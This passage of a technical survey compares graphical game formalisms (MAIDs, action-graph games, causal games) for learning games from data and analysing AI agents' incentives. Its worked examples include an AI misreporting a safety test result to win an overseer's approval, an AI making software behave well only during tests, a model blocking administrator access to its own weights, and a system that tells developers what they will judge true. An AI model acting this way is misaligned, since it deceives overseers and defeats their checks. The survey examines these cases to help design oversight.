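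*On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games* (Honorio, 2016) finds that, for sparse graphs, the number of observations any method needs grows in proportion to $kn\log^2 n$. Going from 100 players to 200 multiplies this number by about 2.6, compared with 1.15 for Ghoshal and Honorio's result. The extra conditions Ghoshal and Honorio place on the game probably explain the difference. *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (2017) addresses the same problem for polymatrix games.

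### Data for other formalisms

An action-graph game can be learned from less detailed records. In the lane game, an observer can count the cars in each lane and time the queues without knowing who drove which car. A morning with 8, 7 and 5 cars in the three lanes gives one payoff for each lane, and the full game has only 60 payoffs. But the observer can't tell from counts alone that lorry drivers mind queues less than car drivers do. To check whether players are interchangeable, the observer has to know which driver chose which lane.

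Learning a MAID also requires a record of what the players saw. In the Tree Killer game, a list of the doctor's visits doesn't show whether Bob calls the doctor only when the tree is sick, unless the list also includes the tree's health. If the arrows are to represent causes, observation may not be enough, as the three games with the same equilibria illustrate, and the observer may have to intervene.

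All these methods assume that the players don't change their behaviour in unexpected ways while they are being observed. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* notes that early methods for modelling other agents usually assumed fixed behaviour, while more recent ones often allow some adaptation.

### Finding the players

So far the observer has known who the players are, but in a complex machine or an organisation it may be unclear which parts are making decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different consequences. A firm will probably change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe won't adjust if someone widens the pipe.

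Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. An experimenter can change either probability and give the mouse time to learn:

| Cheese on the right | Mouse reaches its chosen side | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
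|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants cheese should choose right in the first and last rows and left in the others. The diagram has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value from its parents. For the choice, the mechanism is the mouse's decision rule. The procedure then has four steps:

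1. Hold everything fixed except two variables or mechanisms, change one and see whether the other responds. Draw an arrow if it does. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese.
2. For each arrow into the decision rule, remove the later effects of the variable whose mechanism changed, and repeat the test. If the mouse gets cheese regardless of its position, it stops responding to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. Getting the cheese has no later effects in the diagram, so its arrow passes this test.
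3. Remove the effects of the mouse's choice. If the choice no longer affects where the mouse goes, the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location. Its earlier response was therefore for the sake of the consequences.
4. Keep the arrows that pass both tests. They run from the mechanisms of payoffs to the mechanisms of decisions. Decisions and payoffs that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

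For decision rules, the arrows found in the first step match those given by Koller and Milch's s-reachability test, extended to chance and utility nodes. Koller and Milch work out what an agent needs to consider from a known diagram, while Kenton and colleagues find it by experiment.

The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Agents must play a subgame-perfect equilibrium after every intervention and always break ties in the same way. The experimenter must be able to give each variable any deterministic rule. Only decisions may show the kind of response to changes that the procedure looks for. Each agent's decisions and payoffs must form a connected group, separate from those of other agents.

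The rule about ties excludes the constant game, in which the mouse always gets the same payoff. The mouse would have no reason to switch sides in that game, so a switch shows that its payoff varies.

The procedure can fail when agents share a payoff. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps a human without knowing exactly what the human wants. Both have the same payoff, so the procedure treats them as a single agent. It can also misclassify a decision as a chance event if the decision affects only someone else's payoff.

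The answer also depends on what the experimenter includes. If we leave the cheese out of the diagram, the mouse's position looks like its goal. Similarly, a thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. By this test, the thermostat counts as an agent only if we include its design process.

### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

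Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. They mainly criticise a score by MacDermott and colleagues, which measures how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises a particular payoff. The score comes from a single-agent model. To show what such a model leaves out, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Each mouse smells the cheese and sees the other's decision, although both decide at the same time.

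Rajcic and Søgaard draw arrows both ways between the mice's decisions, which creates a cycle, and conclude that the problem is computationally intractable. But if the mice decide simultaneously, neither can see the other's choice first, so a MAID has no arrow between the decisions. The cycle appears only in the relevance graph, where it is allowed. If the mice react to each other over time, each observation and each step gets its own node. They acknowledge that MAIDs can represent such games, but object that solving them takes exponential time. That can be true of large games, but it doesn't make the answer subjective.

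They also object that the analyst has to assume in advance whether the mice are competing or cooperating. A simpler version of their example shows why this matters. Suppose each mouse goes left or right without slipping, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.6. Competing mice get half each if both find it. Cooperating mice each get 1 if either finds it. If one mouse goes right, these are the other's expected payoffs:

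| | Cheese on the right with probability 0.6 | Cheese on the right with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing, goes right | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Competing, goes left | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cooperating, goes right | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Cooperating, goes left | 1 | 1 |

When the cheese is on the right with probability 0.6, competing mice and cooperating mice can both settle on going to opposite sides. An observer who ignored the first mouse might conclude that the second, which goes where cheese is less likely, doesn't want any. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a single-agent model can mislead. But an experimenter can find out which kind the mice are, instead of assuming it, by raising the probability to 0.9. Competing mice will then both go right, while cooperating mice will still split up.

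They also object that different goals can produce the same behaviour, which is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin, and a mouse may want this piece of cheese or any food. An experiment can distinguish two goals only if they lead to different behaviour in a situation the experimenter can create. Goals that produce the same behaviour in every test may still lead to different behaviour later.

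Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, accept that any variable counts as an agent if we give it a constant payoff. They call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour changes in response to some change elsewhere. This excludes the rock but not a mouse that switches sides for no reason. The mouse still qualifies because every response is optimal when payoffs are constant. Excluding it requires something like Kenton and colleagues' rule about ties.

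Jørgensen and colleagues also study when several agents act as one. Their example is an actor-critic program, in which the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims for high rewards, but together they behave like an agent that does. The analyst can describe the program as one agent or two, but the one-agent description is valid only if it faithfully captures the cause-and-effect relationships in the two-agent description, regardless of the analyst's preferences.

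### Language models

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a language model that blocks administrator access to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model might be protecting its weights, guarding every file on the server or following an instruction. An experimenter could move the weights to another machine or remove the instruction, then see whether the model still blocks access.

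A model may also fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures a system's abilities in controlled tasks, then calculates the best result the system could achieve with those abilities. Comparing this with its actual result gives an estimate of how willing the system is to use its abilities for the task.

Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by trial and error won't adapt to new consequences of their actions unless someone retrains them. A language model might adapt if its prompt describes the change, which would make experiments much easier to run. But this works only if the model treats the description as true. If it responds as though the description is only a test and ignores the change, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the consequences don't affect its decisions.

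## Which formalism suits the analysis of AI agents' incentives?

The designers of an AI system choose its training objective, so unlike an outside observer, they don't have to start from its behaviour. They want to predict what that objective will lead the system to do, whether the system would gain by observing, influencing or misreporting something, and whether a change in the design would remove that gain.

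MAIDs suit the analysis of AI agents' incentives well if there are only a few agents with different roles, because a designer can follow the arrows from a decision to a payoff and see which arrow to remove. Action-graph games suit large populations of similar agents better.

### An AI that wants approval

An AI system sees the result of a safety test on new software and reports it to an overseer as good or bad. The overseer sees only the report and then approves or refuses the software. The result is good with probability 0.7. The AI gets 1 if the overseer approves and 0 otherwise. The overseer gets 1 for approving after a good result, −4 for approving after a bad one, and 0 for refusing.

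In the MAID, one information edge runs from the result to the report and another from the report to the approval decision. The AI's utility depends only on the approval decision, while the overseer's depends on both that decision and the result. This is the signalling game with a single bit, so seven numbers describe it.

The only directed path from the report to the AI's utility passes through the overseer's decision, so the AI can gain from a report only by changing what the overseer does. If the overseer takes reports at face value, the AI's expected utility is 0.7 if it tells the truth and 1 if it always reports a good result. Always reporting a good result gives the overseer an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

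An overseer who foresees this will refuse everything in every Nash equilibrium. If one report had a better chance of approval than the other, the AI would always send it. That report would then carry no information, and approving without information is worth −0.5, so the overseer would refuse it. The two reports can't have the same positive chance of approval either, because approving would have to be worth at least 0 after each report, and its average value is −0.5.

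If the overseer can also see the test result, the diagram gains an information edge from the result to the approval decision. The overseer then approves after good results and refuses after bad ones, whatever the AI reports. The report is now ignorable by Milch and Koller's test, so we can delete its edge to the approval decision. That leaves no path from the report to the AI's utility, so the AI gains nothing by misreporting.

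| | AI's expected payoff | Overseer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer trusts every report | 1 | −0.5 |
| Overseer expects misreporting | 0 | 0 |
| Overseer sees the result | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A graphical game of this situation has two nodes joined by an edge, both before and after the change. At first each side has four complete plans, so the game has 32 payoffs. Once the overseer can respond to both the result and the report, the overseer has 16 plans and the description grows to 128 payoffs, four times as many, even though the change made the problem simpler.

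The graph of a temporal action-graph game (TAGG) would have a node for each report and one each for "approve" and "refuse". Unlike the MAID, it shows that the overseer's payoff depends on the test result only if they approve. But a TAGG lists what each player observes separately from its arrows, so letting the overseer see the result wouldn't change the graph.

### Are the arrows causes?

To predict the effect of a design change, we need to know what causes what, and a MAID doesn't necessarily show this. Suppose the software has a 0.7 probability of being safe, and the test always detects whether it is. The natural diagram has an arrow from the software's safety to the test result. If we reverse the arrow, we get another valid MAID with the same probabilities and equilibria. But suppose somebody leaks the test questions to the developers, so that the result is always good. The natural diagram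 still gives a probability of 0.7 that the software is safe, whereas the reversed one gives 1.

Hammond and colleagues deal with this problem in causal games, where every arrow must represent a causal link. In Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, models on the first level can predict one variable from observations of others, models on the second can also predict the effects of interventions, and models on the third can be used to work out what would have happened had something been different. Hammond and colleagues place MAIDs between the first two levels, because decisions in a MAID already work like interventions but the paths between other variables need not be causal.

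A causal game can also represent how agents choose their decision rules. It adds a node, called a *mechanism variable*, for each variable's mechanism, such as the AI's decision rule or the probability of a good result. Arrows between these nodes show what the agents take into account when they choose their rules. In the original approval game, the AI's rule and the overseer's rule depend on each other. Causal games allow this cycle because the two rules only have to be consistent with each other, and neither has to come first.

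A *rationality relation* specifies which rules an agent might choose, given the other mechanisms. Usually these are the agent's best responses, but they could also be all rules within some margin of the best. We could even represent a gullible overseer with a relation that always selects the rule "believe the report". Since a relation can allow several rules, a game can have several outcomes, and we may have to phrase a causal question as "does this change help the overseer in every equilibrium?"

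The answer can also depend on whether agents know about a change before they choose their rules. Suppose engineers force the AI to report truthfully. If they do this after the overseer has settled on refusing everything, the overseer goes on refusing and both sides still get 0. Hammond and colleagues call this a *post-policy* intervention, and we calculate its effect by solving the original game and then making the change. If the overseer learns about the change before choosing a rule, the overseer starts to trust the reports and both sides get 0.7. To calculate the effect of this *pre-policy* intervention, we change the game and then solve it.

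Some agents may know about a change while others don't. For example, a company might give its overseer access to the test results without telling the AI. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to such cases, in which each agent chooses its rule based on the interventions it can see. The paper also proves that every causal intervention can be built from a set of primitive ones, such as fixing a variable's mechanism.

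Questions about what would have happened require a *structural* causal game, in which every chance variable is a fixed function of its parents and some random noise. Suppose the AI always reports that the result is good, the overseer has just refused the software, and we want to know whether they would have approved it if they had seen the result. First we update the probabilities on the report and the refusal, though neither is evidence about the result. Then we change the game so that the overseer sees the result and responds to it. Finally we calculate the probability of approval, which is 0.7. If we had also learned that the result was good, it would be 1.

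### Testing a diagram for incentives

If there is only one agent and it makes one decision, a designer can find many possible incentives from a causal diagram without knowing any probabilities or payoffs. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give tests for four of them. In this table, $X$ is any variable the designer is interested in:

| Incentive | Meaning | What to look for in the graph |
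|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent would do better if it observed $X$ | After adding an arrow from $X$ to the decision, an open path from $X$ to a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and its other observations |
| Response incentive | Every optimal decision rule responds to changes in $X$ | A directed path from $X$ to the decision, after deleting edges from ignorable observations |
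| Value of control | The agent would do better if it could set $X$ | A directed path from $X$ to a utility, after the same deletions |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent can affect its utility by influencing $X$ | A directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility |

As with s-reachability, the absence of a path rules the incentive out, but the presence of one shows only that the incentive is possible.

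In one of their examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school's teaching quality affects the student's grades. Gender has no effect on grades, so the prediction need not depend on it. But a path runs from race through the school to the prediction, so there may be a response incentive on race. If there is, every optimal model is unfair in the sense that some students would get a different prediction if their race were different.

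The university can remove this incentive by leaving the student's school out of the model's inputs. However, race then has value of information, which it didn't have when the school was an input. If another input turned out to be correlated with race, using it could make the model's predictions more accurate. The graph also doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses without the school.

Another example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward when the user clicks on them. A path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions, for instance by making the user more emotional and therefore more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path through the changed opinions, but the system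 still has a reason to choose posts that the user would like. It works only if the separate model accurately predicts what the user would have clicked on before seeing the recommendations.

To apply these tests to the approval game, we have to fix the overseer's decision rule so that the AI is the only agent. Before the change, no path leads from the test result to the AI's utility once the report is known. The AI can therefore ignore the result and has no response incentive on it, so its objective gives it no reason to tell the truth.

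After the change, we can't use these tests to confirm that the problem is gone. A fixed overseer who sees both the result and the report might still respond to the report, so the path from the report through approval to the AI's utility remains. To rule out this path, we have to model the overseer as a second agent who chooses well.

### When other agents react

A single agent never does worse by observing more, since it can always ignore what it sees. In a game, it may do worse because the other players expect it to use the information. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two firms that sell the same product. Suppose the price is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If the second firm can see the first firm's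 output before choosing, the first produces 60 and the second does best by producing 30. The first firm then earns 1,800 and the second earns 900.

Seeing the test result helped the overseer in the approval game, but we needed the payoffs to know that. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on how the game may change, almost any game can have a negative value of information for a player. They also give conditions under which a change leaves every player with less information and a higher payoff.

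For games with several agents, Pfeffer and Gal identified four *reasoning patterns* in 2007. Each is a way in which a decision can matter to the agent who makes it, and each has its own graphical test. Variations on the approval game illustrate them:

- **Direct effect.** The AI's decision affects its own payoff without going through anybody else's decision, as when writing a long report costs it something.
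- **Manipulation.** The AI changes what the overseer would gain from a decision. It might fix a fault in the software and let the overseer see that it has done so, which makes approval more attractive.
- **Signalling.** The AI knows something that matters to the overseer and communicates it through its actions.
- **Revealing or denying.** The AI controls how much the overseer finds out, for example by choosing how thorough a test to run, even if it doesn't know the result itself.

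Pfeffer and Gal proved that if a decision fits none of these patterns, the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. The proof assumes that agents ignore irrelevant information. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, use this result to simplify MAIDs. Their algorithm replaces each decision that fits no pattern with a random choice, removes edges from observations the agent can ignore, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It runs in polynomial time, and the order in which it considers the decisions doesn't affect the final diagram. Any equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original if the agents make the replaced decisions at random.

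The algorithm removes the AI's report from the original approval game, although the game looks like a case of signalling. The AI wants approval whatever the test result is, so it can ignore the result, and the algorithm deletes the information edge from the result to the AI's decision. The report then contains no information, so the overseer can ignore it too. This matches the equilibria above, in which the overseer refuses everything.

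The designers could change the AI's payoff instead of what the overseer sees. Suppose the AI has to pay a fine of 2 if the overseer approves the software after a bad result. Approval is then worth −1 to the AI in those cases, and truthful reporting becomes an equilibrium that gives each side 0.7. The diagram has a new arrow from the result to the AI's utility, so the AI can no longer ignore the result and the signalling pattern survives. The equilibrium in which the overseer ignores all reports still exists. Somebody also has to learn the true result eventually to impose the fine.

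Following the path from the report to the AI's utility shows how the AI could exploit an overseer who trusts it, while Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm shows that a careful overseer has no reason to listen. A designer who used only the algorithm might wrongly conclude that the report is harmless. Hammond and colleagues included the reasoning patterns in PyCID, so designers can check for them automatically.

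### When nobody can check the answer

Both ways of fixing the approval game require somebody to learn the test result. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study AI systems that answer questions whose answers their developers can't observe. In their main example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. The developers see the same measurements but not the sunshine, so they can't base a reward on it, and the causal diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the AI's utility.

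The developers want an honest system, one that reports what it believes, but training might instead produce a system that predicts what the developers will judge to be true. Suppose the developers assume the sun was shining whenever it was warm and dry, and this happens to be right in every training example. Both kinds of system then get perfect scores. Later, a faulty thermometer gives a high reading on a dry, cloudy day. An honest system that realises the thermometer is faulty answers that it was cloudy. The other system answers that it was sunny, and the developers mark its answer as correct.

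Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method can't guarantee an honest system if it depends only on how the system behaves, even if all the feedback during training is correct. More precisely, the result covers methods that have no preference among systems that perform optimally under every change in their environment. A system with good scores may therefore be honest or dishonest. The proof leaves open whether methods that examine how a system works internally could guarantee honesty. Friedl and colleagues mention research that tries to predict a language model's beliefs in this way.

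### Incentives of groups

A group of AI systems may pursue a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that individually harmless systems could combine their abilities, for example to carry out a cyberattack. In their actor-critic program, the actor seeks high ratings from the critic. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and another earns 3. An accurate critic rates the second higher, so the actor chooses it. If the first action's reward rises to 5, the critic changes its ratings and the actor switches. A designer who checked the two parts' objectives separately might not notice that together they seek reward.

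Their test of whether a single agent can stand in for the parts comes from the theory of *causal abstraction*. They also measure how closely a group of voters resembles a single agent under different voting rules.

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses MAIDs to steer a group of agents by guiding only one of them. The agents learn to cooperate by trial and error. Suppose two robots meeting in a corridor can pass equally well if both keep left or both keep right, but their designers prefer that they keep right. If the designers train one robot to keep right, the other does best by keeping right too, so it needs no guidance.

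In Liu and colleagues' diagrams for agents without guidance, the relevance graph has a cycle, so agents that learn separately may end up with strategies that don't match. The cycle disappears if an outside coordinator guides all the agents or if the designers guide only one. To guide an agent, Liu and colleagues add a variable that influences its decision and train that variable to increase the sum of the team's main payoff and a secondary one. They report that the method worked in simple simulated environments and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and that the relevance graphs correctly indicated which learning methods would work. But a cycle only means that separate learning can fail, and two robots that learn separately might still both start keeping left.

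Most of these diagrams describe a single round of decisions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* builds a model of recurring decisions from smaller diagrams that share variables. For example, a person's savings link what they spend this year to what they can spend next year, so we can solve next year's problem first. The diagram can also include what the agent remembers and how much remembering it reduces the agent's payoff, so the model doesn't have to assume that the agent updates its beliefs perfectly. So far the model covers only one agent, and extending it to games is future work.

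### When the diagram is wrong or too large

The conclusions of an incentive analysis depend on the diagram having the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know many of them, because they chose what the system observes and what it gets rewarded for. But they can miss others. If the AI in the approval game also wrote the software, it might make the software behave well only during tests. A path would then run from how the AI wrote the software, through the test result, to approval. Letting the overseer see the result would stop the AI from misreporting it, but would give the AI a reason to cheat on the test.

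The AI's objective may also be uncertain, because developers can reward an AI for approval without knowing whether it will pursue approval after training. In the weather example, two systems with different aims earn the same rewards. A diagram that uses the training reward as the AI's utility shows what the reward encourages, which may differ from what the system will do.

The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The approval game would have the same diagram if approval were worth a thousand times less to the AI, although a small penalty for lying would then be enough to keep it honest. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams.

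Predictions about several agents also depend on how well the agents reason. An overseer who trusts the AI will approve everything and lose 0.5 on average, whereas equilibrium analysis predicts that the overseer will refuse everything. A causal game can represent a trusting overseer, but the analyst has to know that the overseer is trusting. Hammond and colleagues also assume that all the agents know the game's probabilities and payoffs, so modelling an AI that misunderstands its evaluation requires an II-MAID.

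Finally, a diagram with a node for every decision becomes unwieldy with many agents. Suppose 1,000 AI agents each send a task to one of three servers, and the waiting time depends on how many choose the same server, as in the lane game. An action graph needs 3,000 payoffs, while even a MAID with counting chains needs about 13.5 million entries.

An action graph suits questions about the whole population of agents, such as whether they will overload a server or use up a shared resource. It is less useful for finding out why one agent would mislead an overseer, because that depends on what the agent and the overseer each know.

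With either notation, the analyst still has to check how the agents actually choose. If the three servers are identical, there is an equilibrium in which each agent picks one at random, so each server gets about a third of the tasks. But if the agents are copies of the same program with the same instructions, they may all pick the same server. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that agents that interact with copies of themselves may need a different notion of rationality.
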